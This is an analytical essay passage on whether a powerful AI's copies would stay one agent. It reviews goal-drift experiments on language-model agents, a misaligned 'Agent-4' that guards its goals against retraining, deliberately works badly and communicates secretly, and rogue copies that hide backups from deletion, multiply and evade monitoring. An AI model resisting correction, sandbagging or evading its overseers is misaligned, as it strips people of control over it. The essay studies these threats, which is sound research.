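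For important decisions, they propose starting a fresh copy from the stored original. The fresh copy has had no chance to drift and needs to learn only what the decision requires. When a copy must work on a problem for a long time, supervisors that spend much less time on that problem can approve each result.

Supervisors may find gradual drift hard to notice. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift can come from a series of actions that each look reasonable, and that a check at the end may find the problem only after much wasted work. The paper's remedy is a separate AI trained to detect and correct drift during the work. If that AI and the one it monitors learned from the same material, both would need watching.

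Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They think that if it also had unchallenged military and economic power, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue that this is feasible but don't claim it is likely. They also assume that the institution's builders have already solved the problem of giving AIs the intended goals, and can use slow, expensive methods because no competitor threatens them. An AI racing against rivals would lack the time and control to do this.

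### What error correction cannot fix

Error correction can restore a stored goal, but it can't determine what the goal means in a situation that nobody foresaw. Suppose an AI wants to preserve forests, and engineers then design a tree that grows in a month and supports no other life. Half the copies decide that a plantation of these trees is a forest, and the other half disagree. Their checksums still match because the stored goal hasn't changed. Resetting the copies to the original wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the original never considered the question.

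New knowledge can also make copies' goals drift apart, even without any new invention. An AI describes its goals using concepts, and learning may change those concepts. After a year of studying ecology, one copy may see a forest as a web of relationships between species, while a copy that manages timber still sees it as a collection of trees. Finnveden and his co-authors think this would be a particular problem if an AI's values, like a person's, were spread across many habits of thought instead of stored separately from its knowledge.

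They suggest ways to tell learning from drift. One is to give a less-informed copy an accurate summary of what a better-informed copy now wants. If the summary describes something the less-informed copy never wanted under any circumstances, the better-informed one has probably drifted. Another is to present the same arguments to several copies in different orders. If the copies' conclusions depend on the order, at least some of those conclusions don't follow from the original goal.

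When the copies can't resolve a question, the institution could choose an option that isn't the best under any interpretation but isn't disastrous under any either. It could also stop its members from considering such questions, even if that meant giving up philosophy. At the extreme, it could halt technological progress so that no new situations arose. An AI with rivals could hardly do this, since they would overtake it.

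A vote on the plantations could prevent a split, though it would not reveal the true meaning of the goal. If the losing half accepted the result, the copies would remain one agent, however much they disagreed. A central interpreter could also settle such questions, and the other copies would only need to be loyal to its rulings. But anyone who corrupted the interpreter would change the goals of every copy, so Finnveden and his co-authors suggest having several interpreters and settling their differences before the other copies act.

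### Experiments on goal drift

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four language models kept to an assigned goal during long tasks in which they managed a simulated investment fund. Instructions told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and later messages urged it to pursue the other goal. A drift score of 0 meant that the model invested as it would have without this pressure, and 1 was the maximum.

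When the models were simply told to pursue profit, their scores over 30 rounds of trading ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling them that this was their only goal greatly reduced drift. In a harder test, the models temporarily pursued profit as a step towards cutting emissions, then had to switch back to cutting emissions directly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell all the stocks it already held. In some of those runs, the temporary phase lasted 64 rounds and over 90,000 tokens (fragments of text).

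The models drifted much less when Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of meaningless text, so the length of the text wasn't the main cause of the drift. The models seemed instead to continue the pattern of their own earlier actions, though the evidence for this was only suggestive.

If models imitate the record they are given, a copy could pick up drift from the system it takes over from. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using newer models in the same simulation. Each model had to resist pressure for 30 rounds, then take over for ten rounds from a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 rounds, then the researchers told it to minimise emissions instead.

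| Model | 30 rounds of pressure | Taking over from GPT-4o mini | New goal after its own 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Almost no drift | Kept to the assigned goal | Switched |
| GPT-5 mini | Almost no drift | Kept to the assigned goal | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning | Almost no drift | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it poorly | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Almost no drift | Adopted the drift | Switched |
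| Qwen3-235B | Almost no drift | Adopted the drift | Kept the old goal |

A fresh copy of Qwen3-235B and one with this history would have had the same weights and current instructions but would have invested in opposite ways. Resetting a copy to its stored weights may therefore not help if it then reads its predecessor's record. The effect depended on the setting, and most of the models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini in a simulated emergency room, where they ranked patients in a queue.

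Drift might also bring copies' goals closer together. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another, and put comments in the code that argued against the rule. When GPT-5 mini was told to skip a security check for speed, it broke the rule in none of the ten runs at first and in all of them by the ninth task. It rarely broke the rule when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Copies of GPT-5 mini with different instructions might therefore drift back towards the values they all learned in training.

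Models can change in other ways during longer tasks. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions of people working with AI agents, mostly on programming. They gave 23 models excerpts from the longest session they tested in depth, which had 9,643 steps, and then asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. Models that normally reply that they have no preferences often named a favourite. Seventeen of the 23 moved away from their usual manner by at least 0.3 points on a three-point scale. The change appeared early and did not grow steadily with session length, and one short reminder largely reversed it.

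Among newer models in a September 2026 extension of the test, Claude Opus 5 changed most and GPT-6 hardly changed. But the scores measure the language a model produces, not its goals, and their size depends on which model assigns them.

Copies of one model can also end up in very different situations by chance. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model lost track of the business in some runs and rarely recovered. Such a copy has become incompetent without acquiring a rival goal.

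These experiments show that context and memory can make copies behave differently, sometimes quickly, but they provide much less evidence about lasting goals. In Arike's, Menon's and Saebo's tests, the goals came from written instructions, and a new session without the old record would have started from the same weights. Arike and colleagues note that they did not study goals a model acquires in training, the kind a misaligned AI such as Agent-4 would have.

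### Agent-4 in a dozen countries

The AI Futures Project's later scenario assumes that the governments running Agent-4 can't change its goals, because it has "perfected the art of goal guarding", meaning it behaves during training in ways that keep its goals from changing. Agent-4 can also refuse to work, or deliberately work badly, if a government's orders conflict with its goals.

The assumption is strongest for copies that nobody alters. Copying a file exactly is easy, so every government starts with the same weights, and Agent-4 doesn't have to solve the harder problem of putting its goals into a new system. Agent-4 is much more capable than the models in the experiments, and most of the newer models resisted pressure that had moved GPT-4o mini.

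Goal guarding offers less protection against a host that edits the weights, fills a copy's memory with false records or cuts the copy off from the others. Governments would have good reason to try these methods, since each wants an AI that serves its own country. If 14 governments tried, and each had an independent 5% chance of lastingly changing its copy's goals, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 51%. With a 1% chance each, it would still be about 13%. Agent-4 would have to be almost perfect at protecting its goals for the scenario's assumption to be safe.

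The defences that Finnveden and his co-authors describe would be hard for Agent-4 to use. The institution they discuss owns its computers and can reset any copy it suspects. Agent-4's copies run on machines that belong to their hosts, and a copy on an isolated military network might have no way to compare itself with the published original. Copies that serve India and Pakistan would need a secret channel to vote on anything. The scenario has Agent-4 and Deep-2 communicate in secret but does not explain how Agent-4's copies would check one another.

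The scenario itself gives a reason to doubt that Agent-4 can fully prevent its own goals from drifting. At the end of 2028, Agent-4 and the other AIs are only fairly certain that they have built their deal into Consensus-1, because giving an AI the right goals is difficult. Agent-4 might be better at keeping its own goals than at creating new ones in another system, but given that uncertainty, it would be surprising if it kept its own perfectly.

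How clear Agent-4's goals are would matter as much as how well it guards them. In this scenario it has already settled on a set of long-term goals. The Agent-4 of *AI 2027* has not, and if copies in a dozen countries worked out what they wanted separately, each could reach a different conclusion even if their weights never changed. They might not notice for a long time, because they would all still want computing power, protection from the United States and a share of space. The disagreement would become apparent when Agent-4 received its quarter of the universe and the copies had to decide what to do with it.

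## Communication delay and physical distance

Copies of Agent-4 spread across a quarter of the universe could not settle a dispute in one conversation. No signal travels faster than light, so the farther apart the parts of an AI are, the longer each waits to hear from the others. The wait also seems longer to an AI that thinks faster. The table shows how long it would seem to an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person, like Agent-4 in September 2027, and to one that thinks a million times as fast.

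| From the Earth to | One-way signal time | How long it seems at 50 times human speed | How long it seems at a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The far side of the Earth, at light speed along the surface | 67 milliseconds | 3.3 seconds | 19 hours |
| The far side of the Earth, through optical fibre | About 100 milliseconds | 5 seconds | 28 hours |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | About 1 minute | 15 days |
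| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 2.5 to 18 hours | 6 to 42 years |
| The nearest star | 4.2 years | 210 years | 4.2 million years |
| The other side of the galaxy | About 100,000 years | 5 million years | 100 billion years |

The million-fold figure comes from comparing neurons, which fire at most about a thousand times a second, with chips, which switch billions of times a second. *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, a LessWrong post from around 2011, estimates that a brain-like design on fast chips could experience a subjective year every thirty seconds.

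The post measures message delays in basic steps of thought, which take a person about a millisecond each. When a message took months to cross a continent, the delay was more than a billion steps. Groups produced new ideas much faster than they could pass them on, and their languages and cultures diverged. Today a message crosses the world in a few hundred steps. For minds a million times faster, the delay would be about 100 million steps, which the post compares to the age of the Roman Empire. For minds a billion times faster, the delay would approach 100 billion steps, as in prehistory, and the post concludes that strong singletons, global governments and modern markets would then be unlikely or impossible.

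Several readers replied that an AI has no reason to be impatient and, if its goals require it to talk to the rest of the world, can wait as long as that takes. One suggested that anyone bored by slow events, such as a bullet crossing a room, could sleep for a few milliseconds.

### When a part has to act alone

Waiting is safe only if nothing urgent happens in the meantime. Suppose an AI makes its decisions at one centre, and something happens at a distance d from it. The news takes d/v to arrive, where v is the speed of the signal. The centre takes a time p to decide, and its order takes another d/v to get back. If the response must come within a time T, the centre can make the decision only if

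2d/v + p ≤ T, which means d ≤ v(T − p)/2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second. Suppose an intruder needs 10 milliseconds to take over a datacentre and a central AI needs 2 milliseconds to decide how to respond. That leaves 8 milliseconds for signals to travel both ways, so the central AI can direct the defence only within 800 kilometres. Any datacentre farther away has to defend itself. If a decision can wait a week, such as where to build a factory, one central AI can make it for the Earth, the Moon and Mars.

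Thinking faster shortens p, so by itself it slightly extends the centre's reach. But the reach shrinks when rivals also think faster, because that shortens T. Stock trading already works this way. Henson's *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* quotes a talk about trading firms hollowing out buildings in Lower Manhattan to be near the point where internet cables enter the city, because an algorithm five microseconds behind its competitors loses. In five microseconds, a signal in fibre can travel only 500 metres and back.

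A part of an AI that acts alone can still belong to the same agent. The AI's centre may have told it in advance what to do in an emergency, or it may be a copy that would reach the same decision as the centre if both had the same information. Distance matters most when each part knows something the other doesn't. Suppose two sites share a reserve of 100 units of computing power, and an attack on either site takes 60 units to repel. If both sites might come under attack at once, neither can safely take 60 without checking with the other. A fixed rule of 50 each keeps them from claiming more than the reserve holds, but a site attacked on its own then falls 10 units short while the other 50 go unused. The AI uses its reserve less efficiently under this rule, but the two sites are still one agent because both accept it.

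### Shared thoughts and shared goals

Distance can make it hard for the parts of an AI to share one train of thought, to coordinate their decisions or to keep the same goals. Under the definition of an agent used here, only a difference in goals splits one agent into several.

Sharing a train of thought is the most sensitive to distance. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post about planet-sized computers, compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time one processing step takes. The ratio of the first to the second is between 0.1 and 10 in a human brain and about 0.3 in a microprocessor. To keep it near one, the system's radius must be less than ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time per step. A system with nanosecond steps can be only centimetres across, and an Earth-sized one can take only about 25 steps a second.

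Running a large machine more slowly does not solve this. Slower circuits give off less heat, so the machine can be larger, but its maximum size increases by a larger factor than the time each step takes. In one of the post's examples, running at 3% of full speed cuts the heat a thousandfold and raises the maximum radius from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. Signals then take a thousand times as long to cross the machine, while each step takes only about thirty times as long. The solution in the post is a hierarchy of fast parts that work in step internally and exchange results on slower timescales. The world might then seem to move at a convenient speed to the system as a whole, even if it seemed frozen to the individual parts.

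Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, derives a similar limit for a unified conscious moment. He assumes that everything in the moment must be present at one instant, and that its parts must exchange signals in both directions within a time window θ. If signals travel at speed v, the system can be at most vθ across when its parts communicate through a central hub, and vθ/2 when every part must communicate directly with every other. With a window of 20 milliseconds and signals in fibre, these limits are 4,000 and 2,000 kilometres. When Bennett added random delays to a simple model, the chance of completing every exchange fell steeply near these sizes.

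Bennett stresses that the limit doesn't apply if his assumptions about consciousness are wrong. Even if they are right, an AI larger than the limit could still be one agent, just as a company can be one agent even though its employees don't share a train of thought.

Communication delay gives a copy whose goals have changed more time before distant copies can respond, though the delay doesn't itself change goals. If the copies on Mars took up new goals, the copies on Earth would not know for 3 to 22 minutes, and an order to reset the Martian copies would take just as long to arrive. For a colony at the nearest star, the news and the order would together take about eight and a half years. The colony's own error correction could fix most changes sooner, unless something changed nearly all its copies at once.

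### Distance on Earth

In most of the catastrophe scenarios, the AIs compete on Earth, where delays are short. Agent-4 could question a copy on the other side of the world and get a reply after what seemed like ten seconds. Agent-5's collective thinks about 200 times as fast as people, so the same exchange would seem to take 40 seconds, which is less time than people regularly wait for a colleague to answer an email.

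The argument that communication delay could divide even the Earth assumes minds much faster than ours. Henson argues that uploaded people would speed themselves up as far as possible, partly because quick thinking is attractive, and that communities would shrink to the distance across which their members could talk normally. He allows two seconds of the speakers' subjective time for a question to travel and the answer to come back. For minds running a million times faster than ours, that distance is about 300 metres. If each mind needed a computer about the size of a coffee cup, a hollow sphere of that diameter could hold 28 million of them in a single layer. At ten million times human speed, the sphere would be a tenth as wide and could hold only 280,000.

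Some of Henson's delays are too long. He calculates that a mind running a million times faster than a human's would experience a 2,169-year wait for a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit, but light makes the round trip in about 2,000 seconds, which would seem like 63 years. In *Henson On Ems*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepts most of the calculation but not the conclusion. He points out that cultures held together when messages took weeks to arrive, and that many separate cultures exist now even though people can talk almost instantly. He adds that running a million times faster should cost a million times more, so many minds could not afford it.

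A host that isolates its copy of an AI separates it from the other copies far more than the speed of light does. If a military network exchanges data with the outside only once a month, the delay is about 26 million times as long as the trip through fibre. Limited bandwidth also separates copies. A link that carries a billion bits a second provides only a thousand bits for each second experienced by an AI running a million times faster than a human, so copies on different continents could build up memories much faster than they could share them. Extra cables would increase the bandwidth but wouldn't shorten the delay.

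### The case that distant colonies would divide

Delays become serious once an AI leaves the solar system. In 2018 Torres argued that people should put off colonising space for as long as possible, because colonies would probably fall into catastrophic wars. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) reconstructs the argument, starting from Hobbes's view that people fight over resources, out of fear and for reputation unless a stronger power keeps the peace. Torres argues that no power could keep the peace between the stars. Colonies would evolve into different species, messages would take too long to support common institutions, and weapons would become too destructive for deterrence to work.

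An AI could avoid the evolution of different species by sending exact copies of itself, but it could not shorten communication delays. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, treats delays of minutes or hours within the solar system as trivial. It compares delays of years or decades between neighbouring stars to those of ancient empires, particularly if colonists live much longer than people do now. It argues that only delays of millennia or more would bring some of the consequences Torres describes.

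The reply also casts doubt on Torres's galaxy-destroying weapons. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as converting more than 3,000 stars like the Sun entirely into energy, and the destruction would take at least ten million years, long enough for an enemy to prepare. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* makes the simpler objection that colonies that don't share resources and rarely communicate have little reason to fight, and that few people would care what neighbours 200 light-years away were doing.

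These replies are reasons to think war between colonies is less likely, but an AI's colonies could still develop different goals while leaving one another alone. The AI would then have split without any conflict.

An argument from natural selection doesn't depend on hostility either. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models a wave of colonies spreading from star to star. Each colony grows for a while, then launches seeds, small craft that found new colonies. The first seed to reach an empty star keeps it. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies can act on their own values, and that the process continues for many generations. The colonies at the leading edge must then be those that advance at the fastest sustainable speed, since slower ones fall behind. On average, only one of the seeds that each of these colonies launches survives to found another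 colony.

Suppose each journey covers ten light-years at half the speed of light. Colonies that wait 100 years before launching take 120 years per generation, while colonies that wait 200 years take 220. After 10,000 years, the quick colonies have advanced about 830 light-years and the slow ones about 450, so the quick ones could have reached roughly six times the volume of space. If an AI launched only colonies that wait 200 years and one of them began launching earlier, its descendants could reach most of the new stars first, without any colony attacking another.

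The advantage of putting everything into speed depends on how many resources fast expansion needs. In a thought experiment on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), two neighbouring civilisations start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If expansion used up most of a star's resources, the Locusts would gain a lot by using everything. If it needed only a small fraction, the Eudaimonians could travel almost as fast and use the rest for what they valued.

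### The case that they would stay united

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate in *Eternity in six hours* that launching self-copying machines towards every galaxy within reach would take at most about six hours of the Sun's energy, collected by power stations around the Sun. Each machine would weigh about 30 grams, carry an AI, and build whatever it needs from the material it finds on arrival. Larger machines or denser dust between the galaxies would require much more energy.

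This plan skips most of the generations in Hanson's model. Machines from the solar system would travel straight to other galaxies, and each arrival would launch more machines towards the stars there. At one extreme, no colony would be more than two steps from the original. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that this leaves little room for values to evolve and makes the project easier to control centrally. They also suggest that a single decision-maker could set the machines' programming, which could then stay unchanged.

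Fewer generations help a great deal but may not be enough. If each generation had a 99% chance of preserving its goals, a colony two generations from the original would have a 98% chance of still sharing them, compared with about 43% after 83 generations, roughly the number that the quick colonies complete in 10,000 years. But the Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, so with a colony at each one, even a 2% failure rate would leave about 5 billion colonies with changed goals. To expect less than one failure, the AI would need a failure rate below one in 250 billion.

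Error correction might protect a colony's goals from random damage, since a colony can do it without sending a message home. It can't settle questions that the original goals don't answer, such as whether a plantation of fast-growing trees counts as a forest, and a central interpreter would take years to reply. A fixed plan avoids this problem if it tells colonies to leave such questions alone, but then they can't use much of what they learn after departure.

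An AI that doesn't trust its colonies to stay loyal could send enforcers with them. Armstrong and Sandberg consider groups that flee a dominant power. Because the universe is expanding, a group that leaves fast enough for the most distant reachable galaxies can escape any pursuit. The best way to stop such a group is to arrive first, so they propose covering most of the reachable universe with "police probes" that wait quietly and prevent unauthorised changes.

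The treaties in *AI 2027* and in Veld's scenario would need the same arrangement, because both divide up space. If Consensus-1 existed only in the solar system, it would learn of a breach by a colony at the nearest star after 4.2 years, and ships travelling at half the speed of light would take another 8.5 years to arrive. A copy of Consensus-1 on each colony ship could respond at once, but the treaty would then last only as long as those copies kept their goals.

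The enforcers would also have to act before a disloyal colony grew strong. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever holds them first could keep them indefinitely. This would protect loyal colonies from disloyal neighbours, but it would also prevent an AI from ever retaking a colony whose goals had changed.

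The colonies' goals may therefore depend mostly on how many agents there are when they leave. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A single agent that controlled every launch could choose long journeys, few generations and strict error correction. Rivals launching at the same time would be under pressure to hurry. *Space races*, a later paper on fast settlement, notes that the long-range model in *Eternity in six hours* was not designed for speed, and that competition within a civilisation might lead to different strategies. The division of space in Veld's scenario would thus hold only if Consensus-1 prevented a race.

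It can be unclear how many agents a group of very distant colonies contains. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry some galaxies so far apart that no signal can pass between them. Bostrom notes that many singletons could coexist if they were too far apart to affect one another. Two colonies separated in this way might have identical goals, but they could never communicate or come into conflict. They could count as one agent or as two agents with the same goals, and the choice would make no difference to what either colony did.

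## Comparisons with evolution, cancer and company mergers

Nobody has yet seen two rival AIs merge, or one AI split into lasting rivals. Living things and companies have joined and split many times, so they are an obvious source of evidence. That evidence applies to AIs only to the extent that the same causes would hold AIs together or pull them apart.

### Units that join in evolution

In a major evolutionary transition, units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) describes how, each time, the larger units begin to vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so natural selection acts on them, and the parts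 lose much of their independence.

In a fraternal transition, relatives stay together. Animals evolved this way, when the offspring of a dividing cell stopped separating. In an egalitarian transition, partners of different kinds join. The complex cells that make up animals, plants and fungi arose this way well over a billion years ago, when one microbe came to live inside another.

A merger of rival AIs resembles an egalitarian transition, because the partners start with different interests. Copies of one AI are more like the relatives in a fraternal transition. A copy of Agent-4 can accept deletion because the other copies have the same goals, just as a skin cell can do without descendants of its own because the body's egg or sperm cells carry the same genes.

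*The first major transition* (2026) reports that egalitarian transitions appear to be the more common kind. Its count includes mutually beneficial partnerships between species, but Rainey notes that the partners in such arrangements keep some autonomy. Many of these partnerships are coalitions by this report's definitions, so their frequency is weak evidence that rival AIs would merge completely.

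One partner in the complex cell became the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey concludes that the partner that starts a transition has no guarantee of controlling the result. A weaker AI would have reason to fear ending up like the mitochondrion, but unlike a bacterium, it could insist before giving up its independence that the successor's goals give weight to its own.

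In evolutionary terms the mitochondrion has still done very well, since nearly every animal and plant cell contains copies of it. A lineage succeeds in evolution by leaving descendants, whatever they do, but an AI with goals would care about what its descendants achieved. For example, an AI that wanted telescopes would not be satisfied with running on every computer in its partner's factories if nobody built any telescopes.

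Biologists have begun to apply these ideas to humans joining with AI. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether growing dependence between the two could produce a new unit of evolution. A Santa Fe Institute news brief (2025) quotes their suggestion that AI could become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual". Applying their reasoning to AIs that join with each other extends it beyond the human-AI case.

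Rainey's 2026 paper considers three ways in which humans and AI could combine. A lasting AI system could change the conditions in which people evolve without reproducing. AI systems could reproduce and evolve as lineages, then form partnerships with people. Or each child could receive an AI derived from the ones its parents used, so that parents passed on the combination of human and AI. The combination can reproduce only in the second and third cases. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey sets out the conditions for such a transition and doesn't predict one.

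By Rainey's standard, Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* would not be a new evolutionary individual. It persists without offspring and has no competitors of its kind, so selection cannot act on it. The competing colonies in Hanson's model of space settlement would come closer to meeting the standard.

Rainey mainly proposes that a lineage can also produce the new component itself, instead of joining with an outsider. Most such components stay inside the organism that made them. For example, a cell that accidentally duplicates a gene has a new part but remains one cell. Other components escape, such as the cancers that spread from animal to animal in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish. These cancers began as cells of a single animal and now live as separate lineages. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited a group have become the means by which the group reproduced.

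A subagent could likewise remain a tool, break away from its parent, or become the part through which the whole system renews itself, as Agent-5 does when it takes over the design of later systems. Rainey warns that people can easily overlook a component that starts as a tool and gradually becomes essential, and anyone counting agents could overlook a subagent in the same way. Rainey also argues that where the parts came from stops mattering once selection acts on the whole, so having created the subagent would not protect the parent.

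### Cancer as cheating

Biologists treat cancer as a breakdown of the close cooperation among an animal's cells. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) defines cheating as breaking shared rules in a way that gives the cheating cell an advantage. It lists five kinds of cooperation that a body depends on, and each has a plausible counterpart among copies of an AI.

| What normal cells do | What cancer cells do | What copies of an AI might do |
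|---|---|---|
| Divide only when the body needs it | Multiply without limit | Start unauthorised copies |
| Die when they are damaged or no longer needed | Survive | Hide backups to avoid deletion |
| Do a specialised job | Lose their specialised form | Abandon their assigned work |
| Share oxygen and nutrients | Draw extra supplies to themselves | Take computing power meant for other copies |
| Maintain the tissue around them | Destroy it | Corrupt shared files and memory |

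Aktipis and colleagues reviewed reports of cancer and similar growths in animals, plants, fungi and algae. In every report, cells that multiplied or survived when they shouldn't also cheated in some other way, such as by abandoning their specialised work. The researchers suggest that a cancer may need both kinds of cheating. If AI copies are similar, a copy that hides from deletion but keeps doing its assigned work is a fairly small problem. It becomes more dangerous if it also takes computing power and uses it to multiply.

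A cell "cheats" without planning to. One of its controls fails, often through a mutation, and its descendants then outnumber their neighbours. A copy of a capable AI could decide to break away but act loyally until it had enough computers to succeed. The comparison with cancer therefore probably understates how hard a disloyal copy would be to catch.

Cancer cells stop cooperating with the body but sometimes cooperate with one another. Aktipis's 2021 Scientific American article, *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It*, describes cancer cells that supply each other with growth signals and help each other hide from the immune system. One study found that clusters of tumour cells in the blood were 23 to 50 times as likely as single cells to start new tumours. *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (2025) treats cancer as an attempt by the cells to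 form a new multicellular unit. If some copies of an AI agent cooperated in this way and had their own procedure for settling disputes, they would be a second agent.

Cooperation could also determine whether such a group survives. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) applies the strong Allee effect from ecology, in which a cooperative population shrinks if it is below a certain size and grows if it is above it. Suppose hidden copies help one another break into computers, so that each day a group of n copies gains n²/1,000 new members, while their developers find and delete a tenth of the group. A group of 50 gains 2.5 copies and loses 5, so it dies out, while a group of 200 gains 40 and loses 20, so it grows. The threshold is 100 copies, and an AI that kept every disloyal group below that size would never face a serious rival from within.

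Isolation is another proposed cause of cancer. According to *Cancermorphic Computing*, cancer cells disconnect from the electrical and chemical network that stores the pattern of the whole organ, and then pursue their own survival and growth. On this account, a cell depends on the network for that pattern, whereas an AI copy carries the AI's goals in its own weights. Cutting a copy off on a military network would therefore free it from supervision without giving it new goals that would turn it into a rival. A small subagent that knew only its own part of a task would be more like the cell.

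#### The cost of preventing it

Elephants have about a hundred times as many cells that could turn cancerous as people do, but they don't get proportionally more cancer. Extra policing of damaged cells may be part of the reason. The gene TP53 can stop a damaged cell from dividing, start repairs or make the cell kill itself. People have two copies of it, and elephants have 40 copies of their version. A large population of AI copies therefore doesn't have to break up, but it would probably need more policing as it grew.

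Elephants' cells are quick to kill themselves when something seems wrong. When Smithsonian Magazine asked the cancer biologist Jessica Cunningham why other animals' cells don't do the same, she said she thought that policing cells to suppress cancer must have large drawbacks, because otherwise animals would do it all the time.

An AI that monitors its copies for changed goals would delete some loyal ones by mistake. In the earlier example, about 12 of 400,000 copies change their goals each month. If monitors wrongly flag 1% of the loyal copies each month, the AI deletes about 4,000 loyal copies to catch at most 12 disloyal ones. It can replace the loyal copies from the stored original within minutes, but it loses whatever they had learned. The computing power used for monitoring might be a larger loss. If watching a copy takes a tenth as much computing power as running it, the AI gives up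 the work of 40,000 copies. An AI in a race would be tempted to skip monitoring, and would be faster for as long as its copies stayed loyal.

Bodies also limit the damage by dividing themselves into compartments. The lining of the gut consists of small pockets called crypts, each with a few stem cells, and *Cancer across the tree of life* suggests that this may stop a mutant cell's descendants from spreading. An AI could similarly run its copies in small groups with little contact, so that a change in one copy's goals could not spread to the rest through shared memory. But the groups would learn from each other more slowly, and the goals of some might diverge without anyone noticing.

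A common origin reduces conflict too. An animal grows from a single fertilised egg, so its cells start with the same genes. Cellular slime moulds, by contrast, are amoebae that live separately until food runs out, then crawl together into a slug. Some cells build a stalk and die, while others become spores and reproduce. When the amoebae come from different families, one family can end up with more than its share of the spores and leave the others to build the stalk.

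If two AIs design one new system and only then copy it, their successor starts like the animal. The joint entity that Agent-4 and Deep-1 form in Veld's scenario is more like the slug, because instances of both AIs work side by side and each side could try to leave the burdensome work to the other. By this comparison, replacing two AIs with a new system is safer than mixing them. However, Aktipis and colleagues don't think that shared descent is strictly necessary for cooperation, because some bacteria gather into large, complex groups without a common origin.

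### Why companies merge and divide

Companies can merge to save the expense of dealing with each other. "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), by the economist Ronald Coase, argues that companies exist because buying every service on the market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a contract for each job. A company avoids many of these transaction costs because a manager can direct the work. It should stop growing when organising one more task inside the company costs as much as buying it outside.

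Running a larger company has its own costs. Managers and staff may serve their own interests instead of the owners', and the owners have to pay to monitor them. Economists call these agency costs. Suppose companies A and B spend 8 a year bargaining and enforcing contracts with each other. If merging would end this expense but add 5 a year in agency costs, they would gain 3 a year by merging. If it would add 10, they would lose 2 a year, so they should stay separate and keep trading.

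Dai expected AIs to replace these yearly costs with a single check of their successor. If the check cost 40 and the merger saved 8 a year, the savings would cover the check in five years and be profit after that. AIs might therefore keep merging well past the size at which companies stop.

That holds only if the successor works alone or through subagents that faithfully share its goals. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the parts of genomes, organisms and corporations can have conflicting goals, and warns that advanced AIs that delegate to subagents may have the same problem. The AI teams that Shen and colleagues tested overlooked ethical constraints when they divided up their work, even though every member had the same overall goal. An AI's agency costs may be much lower than a company's, but a successor with thousands of subagents would continue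 to incur them.

Company mergers have an important advantage over AI mergers because both companies' owners want money, so shares in the combined company can settle what each side gets. In Veld's scenario, NeuroMorph's shareholders accept a 40% stake. An AI that wants factories and one that wants telescopes have no such common aim, and no court would enforce the terms of their merger.

Some company mergers are later reversed. Daimler-Benz and Chrysler announced a merger of equals in 1998, but the German company sold most of Chrysler in 2007. eBay bought PayPal in 2002 and made it independent again in 2015. Even a reliable figure for how often company mergers fail would be poor evidence about AIs, because a merger usually counts as a failure when it makes less money than its owners hoped. Two merging AIs would care whether their successor kept serving both of their goals. A company merger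 can fail by that standard and still be highly profitable, if one side's managers push out the other's.

Company break-ups suggest that an AI merger could be undone if both AIs kept running within a joint system. Daimler could sell Chrysler because Chrysler still had its own factories, brands and staff. Similarly, either AI in a joint system could later try to leave with its share of the computers. A successor that replaced both AIs would have no such separate part to split off.

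Owners also decide on most company break-ups, and they can profit from both halves. PayPal's separation, for example, didn't require a staff rebellion. A misaligned successor has no owner above it to order a division, and would divide itself only if that served its goals. Splits within an AI are therefore more likely to resemble a revolt than a planned break-up.

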